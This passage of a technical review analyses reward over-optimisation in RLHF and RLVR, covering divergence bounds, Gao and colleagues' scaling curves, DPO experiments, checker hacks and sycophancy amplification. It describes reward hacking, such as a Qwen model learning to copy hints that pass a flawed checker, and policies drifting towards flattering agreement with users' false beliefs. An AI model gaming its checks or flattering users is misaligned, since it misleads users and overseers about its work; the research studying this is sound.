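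$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D + \ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda f)\big]\Big) \le \frac{D}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, as *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training groups of language models, works out for bounded functions. Repeating the argument with $-f$ covers movement in the other direction, so

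$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le \sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

Mroueh proves this inequality for the reward, where it limits how much any training algorithm can gain at a given divergence. The inequality also applies to proxy error. The Pinsker bound is a special case, because any error confined to an interval of width $M$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=M/2$.

| Total divergence (nats) | Error in an interval of width M | Sub-Gaussian error |
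|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1M | 0.2σ |
| 0.5 | 0.5M | 1.0σ |
| 2 | M | 2.0σ |
| 10 | M | 4.5σ |
| 27 | M | 7.3σ |

From 2 nats on, the Pinsker bound gives no information, because no change of policy could move the average by more than $M$. The sub-Gaussian bound keeps growing with the square root of the divergence. Normally distributed error can attain it exactly, so improving it requires further assumptions. The last row shows the divergence at which gold reward peaked in the PPO run of Wang, Liu and Blanchet described earlier.

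Slightly heavier tails weaken the guarantee. When the probability of an error falls only exponentially with its size, Mroueh's version adds a term $cD$, where $c$ measures how heavy the tail is. With $\sigma=c=1$, the limit at a divergence of 10 nats rises from 4.5 points to 14.5. For heavy-tailed error, this method gives no limit.

Developers usually set $\beta$ and not $D$, so they need a link between the two. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) applies the sub-Gaussian inequality to the penalised objective. If the proxy reward has parameter $\sigma_{\hat r}$ under the reference policy, that objective can exceed the reference policy's value by at most $\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{2D}-\beta D$. A policy that does no worse than the reference on this objective must therefore satisfy

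$$D \le \frac{2\sigma_{\hat r}^2}{\beta^2}$$

With $\sigma_{\hat r}=1$, this limit is 2 nats at $\beta=1$ but 200 nats at $\beta=0.1$. A penalty implies a limit on total divergence, but the limit may be far too loose to keep the proxy gap small.

$\sigma$ for the proxy error is harder to estimate than it appears from the formula. Suppose an exploit occurs in one reference response in a million, and the error is one point on that response and zero on the rest. The standard deviation of the error is 0.001, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is 0.19. A policy can produce the exploit in half of its responses at 6.2 nats, which raises the gap by 0.5 points. Using the standard deviation as $\sigma$ would give a bound of only 0.0045 points on the gap's growth at 10 nats. A sample of 10,000 reference responses would usually contain no example of the exploit.

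### What the guarantees leave open

Both inequalities limit growth in the proxy gap, which is different from guaranteeing improvement. Since true reward is proxy reward minus proxy error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]\big) - \sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

Suppose training gains 3 points of proxy reward at 10 nats. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, true reward must have risen by at least 0.76 points. If $\sigma$ is 1, it could have fallen by as much as 1.47. In the PPO run, proxy reward had risen by 2.35 points at the peak, so this argument would have guaranteed an improvement only if $\sigma$ was below 0.32. Gold reward actually rose by 1.20. A run can improve without the guarantee, but detecting the improvement then requires fresh evaluations.

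The guarantees are also relative to the reference policy, which may already produce responses that the reward model overrates. Wahi illustrates the difference with five possible responses and two faulty reward models:

| Response | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy that overrates rare responses | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
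| Proxy that overrates a common response | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. Under the proxy that overrates rare responses, the true reward of the exact penalised optimum rises as the penalty weakens, reaching 0.67 at about 1.2 nats of divergence from the reference, then falls to 0.40 at 2.7 nats. A bound of 1 nat would stop the policy at about 0.66, just below the peak.

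The same bound is useless against the other proxy. True reward falls from the start and is down to 0.09 within half a nat. A policy that always gives response *a*, which is worthless, is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. The Pinsker inequality still holds throughout, since the gap grows by 0.46 and the inequality allows 0.56. The bound fails because the overrated response was already common under the reference policy, so a policy can give it every time without diverging much.

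In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy overrates one of three responses. A policy 0.28 nats from the reference has a smaller proxy gap than a policy 0.013 nats away, because the first moved away from the overrated response and the second moved towards it.

### Errors in automatic checkers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same limitation for pass-or-fail checkers. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p_0$ be the reference policy's pass rate. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of pass rate minus $\beta D$, that objective never falls. Since the pass rate cannot exceed 1,

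$$D \le \frac{1-p_0}{\beta}$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits the probability of a hack:

$$|p_H(\pi)-p_H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

If 1% of the reference policy's responses are reward hacks, then at most 11% of the responses from a policy within 0.02 nats of it are hacks. If the reference policy's rate is 30%, the other policy's rate is between 20% and 40%. The bound can therefore guarantee a low hack rate only if the divergence is small and the reference policy seldom hacks.

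Guaranteeing so small a divergence would take a very large penalty. With a pass rate of 30%, keeping $D$ below 0.02 nats by this argument requires $\beta=35$. At that strength the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by only 1.03, so it learns almost nothing. The true divergence there is far below 0.02 nats, which shows how loose the inequality for $D$ can be. At $\beta=0.1$ the inequality allows a divergence of up to 7 nats, which is too weak a bound to limit hacks at all.

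Moya and colleagues also prove that tuning the penalty cannot solve the problem in general. Two tasks can have the same checker and reference policy even though the correct responses of one are the hacks of the other. Training then uses the same scores and penalty on both tasks, so it produces the same policy. Any update that makes hacks rarer on one task makes correct responses rarer on the other. A penalty may work well on a particular task, but no penalty computed only from the policy, the reference and the checker can guarantee fewer hacks on every such task without reducing correct responses on some of them.

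They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct examples, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After GRPO, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed, but 2.2% were correct.

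Exact optimisation of a penalised pass-or-fail reward would have preserved the starting ratio of correct responses to hacks. If the model had matched its examples, roughly half the accepted responses would then have been correct. Real updates, however, change both groups through shared weights. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, hacks can gain because they contribute to the gradient themselves and because updates that favour correct answers over failures may favour hacks even more.

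The result reversed when the researchers labelled accepted responses as right or wrong and used the labels to correct the updates. Of the test responses, 97.2% were then correct. Labelling only a quarter of the accepted responses still gave 95.2%.

Dymetman describes another way real policies depart from the ideal optimum. A network may be unable to represent the reference policy restricted to passing responses, so training can only produce imperfect substitutes. In Dymetman's example, one substitute passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions. The other passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single response. The second scores higher on the penalised objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06. If that single response were a hack, the penalty would not have prevented the policy from collapsing onto it.

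Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far practical algorithms are from the optimum. At the optimum, the gain in proxy reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the relative entropies between the policy and the reference in both directions. They estimated the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and divergence from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, for one summarisation task and one safety task. PPO and GRPO fell well below this optimum at every divergence tested. The inequalities for the proxy gap still apply to these policies, because those inequalities hold for any policy at a given divergence, but results that assume the exact optimum may not apply.

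### Limits on behaviour and limits on edits

The proxy-gap inequalities require a limit on what the system does, not on how much developers change it. Wahi draws this distinction when comparing weight training with prompt editing. A one-line instruction can transform a model's answers, while a long addition may barely affect them, so capping the number of edits does not usefully bound $D$. Like an update bound, a cap on edits per round also lets many small changes add up to a large one.

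Choosing the best of several answers does limit behaviour, without any training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference policy writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Under mild conditions, Mroueh proves that

$$D \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The upper bound on best-of-$n$'s divergence from the reference policy is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-$n$ came close to the optimal trade-off, while PPO and GRPO fell short of it. Best-of-$n$ can still over-optimise, though. In Wahi's five-response example with rare errors, its true reward peaked at about 0.68, then fell towards 0.10 as the number of samples grew to 4,096.

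Wahi also models limited prompt editing as a restricted family of changes to the same five probabilities. The limit helped with the rare errors, and true reward ended at 0.60. With the common error, true reward ended at 0.04, even though the permitted change was the same size.

### The price of staying close

The reference penalty discourages unusual responses whether they are good or bad. He et al. point out that if two images get the same score but the reference model is much less likely to produce one of them, the optimal policy keeps that one rare. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that starts a million times rarer than the ordinary answer must score 1.4 points higher to become equally likely, whether it is a correct and original solution or an exploit.

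He and colleagues report that as the policy improves, the penalty can come to dominate the objective and slow further learning. *Scaling Up RL* describes the same effect in reasoning models, but also reports that the penalty preserved variety in the responses more stably than the other measures tried. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue more broadly that such limits suppress valuable improvements.

A defender of the penalty can accept all of this and still argue that the penalty is appropriate when the reward model is frozen. Original solutions and new exploits are both high-scoring responses unlike those that annotators compared. Until someone judges them, the score alone is no reason to treat them differently.

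## How true reward rises and falls with divergence in experiments

Inequalities can limit how fast the proxy gap grows with total divergence, but experiments are needed to find where true reward starts to fall. In most experiments, true reward rises as the policy diverges from its starting point, peaks and then declines, even when the training method limits every update. The position of the peak depends on the reward model, the training method and the policy, and nobody has found a level of divergence that is safe in general.

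### The founding measurements

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. Their initial policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They froze each proxy and optimised against it with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

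One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a garbled sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Gold reward on a single prompt is erratic, so the trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

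### Two curves and their peaks

Let $D$ be the total divergence from the initial policy and $d=\sqrt{D}$. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted average gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ and the second for PPO. The constants come from fitting the curves, and these two betas are unrelated to the strength of the reference penalty.

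For best-of-$n$, gold reward peaks where the derivative $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - 2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}d$ is zero, at $d=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$. It falls back to its starting value at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence at the peak.

For PPO the derivative is $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}, \qquad D^* = e^{2(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1)}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*$$

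Gold reward returns to its starting value at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak divergence. With the invented values $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.4$, the peak comes at 20 nats and the return to zero at 148. Small changes in $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ move both a long way:

| $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ (with $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}=1$) | Divergence at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak | Divergence at return to zero (nats) |
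|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

This sensitivity matters because $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ constant across proxies of different sizes, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave a higher peak at a greater divergence. A divergence budget chosen for one reward model could be far too loose for a smaller one and needlessly tight for a larger one.

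The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results of a run with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula is rougher, and its infinite slope at zero means it cannot be right for very small divergences. Neither formula can hold for arbitrarily large $d$ if gold reward is sub-Gaussian under the initial policy, because average gold reward could then fall no faster than in proportion to $d$.

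### Training steps and the cost of reinforcement learning

Divergence in the unpenalised PPO runs grew roughly quadratically with the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. According to the fitted curve, gold reward should therefore return to its starting value after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to peak. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

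PPO also diverged much further than best-of-$n$, both to achieve the same gain in gold reward and before gold reward began to fall. Best-of-$n$'s divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas PPO's changes compound from one update to the next. A limit of 6 nats would allow best-of-1,000 sampling but might stop a PPO run while gold reward was still rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that relative entropy is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

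The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of divergence. PPO at first needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

### The reference penalty as early stopping

To test the reference penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, which affected gold reward much as ending the run early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward, so penalised runs had a larger gap between the two.

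Stopping early is still useful if the policy stops near the peak in true reward. But to choose a penalty that stops it there, a developer needs the same measurements of true reward that they could use to decide when to end a run without a penalty.

Because of this result, the researchers set the reference penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs. PPO still restrained each update, yet gold reward peaked and then fell. These runs are direct evidence that PPO's usual restraint on updates does not prevent over-optimisation. They do not show what a tighter restraint would have done, because the researchers mostly kept PPO's default settings.

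Gao and colleagues reported, but could not explain, that slowing the growth of total divergence indirectly, through PPO's restraint on each update, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on divergence from the reference policy. This must mean a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward, because gold reward at a given divergence was the same with either method. The penalty may discourage changes that add divergence without raising the proxy score, so the policy earns more proxy reward per nat. That would explain the larger gap under the penalty, but not why gold reward didn't rise too. The difference in proxy reward also shows that real PPO runs depart from the single path that exact updates would follow.

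The researchers warn that the penalty result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size. Ackermann and colleagues' tests of reference resets are further evidence that true reward depends on how the policy diverges as well as how far.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They rely on the formula for the optimal policy under a reference penalty, which also works backwards. Any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, puts that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

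$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even without a frozen reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions, and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

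For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as divergence kept growing. IPO diverged less at a given $\beta$, and its win rate was less prone to decline.

Gao's PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in $D$. The best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The rise and fall therefore also occurs in direct alignment, but the fits are too close to choose between the two formulas.

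An example from the same paper shows how over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the dataset compares the first two twice, with each winning once. For every positive $\beta$, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy changes the probabilities of those two responses by the same factor. The policy can therefore minimise the loss while cutting both probabilities almost to zero and giving nearly all the probability to the third response, which no annotator saw. In DPO the penalty acts only through the responses in the dataset, so it does not reliably limit total divergence.

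Rafailov and colleagues found that tightening the penalty also had an unwelcome side effect, which was to make response length alone a better predictor of the reward implied by the policy. The link was also stronger in smaller models. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to diverge from the reference policy relies on the simplest patterns in the data, such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the decline.

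*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also says that performance commonly rises and then falls as divergence grows in direct alignment methods. It compares DPO with variants that adjust the penalty or the reference policy, and finds that they trade off performance and divergence differently. Its own variant reached a better peak than DPO. The best performance achievable at a given divergence therefore depends on the algorithm.

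### Newer models and larger judges

Later reinforcement-learning experiments mostly support Gao and colleagues' finding that unpenalised training eventually over-optimises, but their results are more favourable to the reference penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy under an 8-billion-parameter gold model and found that PPO without a penalty over-optimised.

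A reward model can also stop giving useful guidance without gold reward falling. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained to write summaries, and each method was run three times. PPO with a frozen reward model stagnated after about 100,000 samples. Runs that retrained the reward model at that point improved significantly, so PPO was limited by the frozen reward model and not by the policy's ability.

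Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the reference penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely and doesn't compare it with a fixed policy. They used the same three Pythia model sizes and summarisation task as Rafailov and colleagues, but trained with reinforcement learning. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained stably with a reference penalty at a learning rate of one millionth, but with the entropy bonus it over-optimised at every reported setting, even at a learning rate twenty times lower.

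Once a policy has drifted, the reference penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus can push the policy further out, because the bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less probable.

Çağatan and Akgün also measured the divergence between successive policies, which makes their experiments unusually relevant to update bounds. In runs with a reference penalty, this divergence stayed bounded even when the penalty was so weak that the policy eventually over-optimised. Small updates and over-optimisation occurred in the same runs, as the derivation for a frozen reward model predicts.

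Tightening the clipping range to as little as 0.0001, from the usual 0.2, did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the entropy bonus. However, the divergence between successive policies kept growing despite the clipping. Because clipping failed to bound the updates, the experiment does not show whether an effective bound would have prevented over-optimisation.

With the learning rate lowered to one ten-millionth, the smallest model trained stably and improved on the fine-tuned starting model, even without the entropy bonus. However, the slower run may have ended before reaching its peak. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so some differences between models could be due to chance.

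The largest recent study of this kind uses judges that write their verdicts as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on pairs of human stories that Reddit users had voted on. They used its labels on story pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a frozen small judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. They rated the policies with Elo scores, which rise as a policy's stories win more comparisons.

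Weakening the reference penalty from $\beta = 0.1$ to $0.002$ raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, although not with every reduction. The recorded divergences at those two peaks were 0.06 and 0.89. The strongest penalty mostly prevented the policy from improving. Raychev and colleagues caution that smoothing had altered the divergence figures and that the experiment establishes no safe threshold. The experiment covered only 260 training steps, so the gold rating could have declined later under the weakest penalty.

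Gains lasted less well when judges reasoned before giving a verdict than when they gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, yet policies trained with them lost an average of 130 points between their best and final gold ratings, compared with 60 for policies trained with verdict-only judges. In one comparison with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501, while the one trained with a verdict-only judge reached 961. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy can safely optimise against it.

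Even the gold ratings need caution, because a judge that compares one pair at a time cannot penalise repetition across stories. At the gold peak of one verdict-only run, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. When a separate 235-billion-parameter model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

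### Why no safe divergence carries over

Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence when trained against the same proxy. If that held generally, developers could measure a safe divergence budget on a small policy and reuse it on a larger one.

Later results do not support this. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further at a given $\beta$ and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less. This may be partly because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model. But Çağatan and Akgün used a separate reward model and found no steady trend with model size. Their middle-sized model over-optimised severely at divergences that did no immediate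 harm to the smallest and largest models. They call usable divergence budgets "inherently model-dependent". In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked first, at about step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy half its size.

The divergence budget also depends on the training algorithm. In the runs by Wang, Liu and Blanchet described earlier, true reward peaked at a divergence 12 nats higher with GRPO than with PPO, with both trained against the same frozen reward model.

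The amount of preference data matters as well. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data raised gold reward, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

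$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $D$ is the sub-Gaussian inequality again. The other limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data carry no information about the rest. No method can do better on average than picking the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

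Once $D$ passes $\ln(1+2pM)$, further divergence cannot raise the limit, so the useful divergence budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but adds at most $\ln 500$, or 6.2 nats, to the budget.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples, and also reweighted samples to approximate the exact optimum under a reference penalty. For the smallest proxy with best-of-$n$ and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. These results are too close to show which is right, but tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. Growth proportional to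 $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse.

These fits concern the height of the peak. The advice to let the divergence budget grow with $\ln M$ comes from the theory, which does not predict a decline in true reward. The theory's ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder can never lower average true reward. The falls in real experiments must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal.

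Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies either. Best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats, and PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so their budgets cannot be applied directly to a PPO run. A developer who wants a limit in nats has to find where true reward peaks for their own policy, reward model and algorithm, using new judgements of the policy's outputs.

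## The case that relative entropy ignores where the reward model is wrong

Relative entropy depends only on how much a policy's probabilities have changed, not on the reward model. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the reference policy even if one has moved towards excellent responses and the other towards responses that the reward model badly overrates. This would help explain why no safe number of nats carries over from one reward model to another, and it suggests that divergence is the wrong thing to limit.

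### The cost of a behaviour

Suppose a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses show some behaviour, and training makes the behaviour universal. The smallest change that achieves this drops every other response and keeps the remaining ones in their original proportions. Each of these becomes $1/p$ times more probable, so

$$D = \sum_{y\ \text{with the behaviour}} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p} = -\ln p$$

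Changing the proportions as well would increase this figure. With a reference penalty of strength $\beta$, the behaviour makes up half of all responses once it scores $\beta\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ points higher than the alternatives.

| Share of reference responses | Divergence if universal (nats) | Score lead needed to reach half, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1.38 |

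Long answers, flattery and bulleted lists are common in ordinary model output, so a policy can use any of them in every response while raising its relative entropy from the reference model by only a few nats. If the reward model overrates one of these features even slightly, the relative-entropy penalty does little to stop the policy from overusing it.

Producing gibberish takes far more relative entropy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model, so a policy that always wrote it would be about 1,340 nats from that model. Writing it in just 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026 points. A reference penalty therefore protects well against nonsense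 but poorly against bad habits that the reference policy already has.

### Flattery

Flattery has the best-developed theory of these cheap exploits. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study answers that agree with a false belief the user has expressed. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. For the optimal policy under a reference penalty, they prove that

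$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[a]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[a] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(a(y),\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

When the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(a,\hat r)/\beta$. Its sign depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strengthening the penalty further shrinks any increase in flattery but does not turn it into a decrease. When the penalty is weak, a few very high-scoring responses can dominate the covariance and reverse its sign.

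Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model always scores agreement one point higher. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time, with a divergence of only 0.12 nats from the reference policy. The effect is small when the reference policy almost always corrects the user, because there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so these answers may differ from what it would write without those instructions.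 Still, when they applied best-of-$n$ to ordinary samples, flattery rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average whenever their average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction are positive. The reward model can therefore favour corrections on average even if annotators choose agreement more often than not. For example, if annotators prefer agreement by 60 to 40 on nine pairs in ten and the correction by 99 to 1 on the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

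Refitting the reward model on new choices by the same annotators would reproduce any such bias, because the bias comes from the annotators and not from the policy's movement away from the data.

### Distance without direction

The penalty does not favour either of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, so at the penalised optimum their probabilities differ only because of their proxy scores. He and colleagues note that if the reward model ranks such a pair wrongly, the optimal policy will favour the worse response.

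The pull towards the reference policy can undo an improvement. Moya and colleagues describe a prompt with one correct and one incorrect response, both of which the checker accepts. Suppose the reference policy writes each half the time, and the current policy now writes the correct one 90% of the time. The scores are equal, so only the penalty affects the policy, moving it back towards writing the incorrect response half the time. Their example uses a penalty on the ratio of the two probabilities, but with only two responses a relative-entropy penalty pulls in the same direction.

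*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in training with imperfect checkers. In one setting, training made wrong answers that the checker accepted rarer than in the base model. Raising the penalty strength to 0.3 restored the base model's mix of right and wrong answers and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, accuracy fell to zero, so returning to the base model's mix would have helped. The penalty is useful only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

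*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These weights may have been too small to keep the policy close to the reference policy, since the earlier inequality can allow about 200 nats even at a weight of 0.1.

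### Failures on a few prompts

RLHF usually averages divergence over prompts, which can hide a complete failure on some of them. Suppose a policy adopts a one-in-a-million behaviour on 1% of prompts and does not change on the rest. Its average divergence is

$$0.01 \times 13.8 = 0.14\ \text{nats}$$

Raising the frequency of some harmless habit from 10% to 29% on every prompt would also give a relative entropy of 0.14 nats. A developer who looked only at the average relative entropy could not tell these two policies apart.

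The inequalities that limit growth in the proxy gap also concern averages, so they don't help here. If the behaviour earns one undeserved point, the average gap grows by 0.01, well within any of those limits, but the gap on the affected prompts grows by one point. A small average loss may be tolerable if it comes from slightly worse poems, but not if it comes from worse answers to questions about drug doses.

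A fixed penalty and a cap have different effects on such a failure. With a fixed $\beta$, the optimal policy on each prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts, so the exploit still has to score $13.8\beta$ points more than the alternatives on each affected prompt. With a cap on average divergence, the optimiser can concentrate the divergence on the prompts that offer the most proxy reward per nat, which may be the ones where the reward model is most wrong. A cap of 0.14 nats on each prompt would limit the exploit to about 1.6% of responses.

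### Small average errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, most of which involve ordinary responses. Suppose it overrates a share $p$ of reference responses by $\Delta$ points and scores everything else correctly. Its average error on reference responses is $\epsilon = p\Delta$. A policy that writes only the overrated responses has an average error of $\Delta$, at a divergence of

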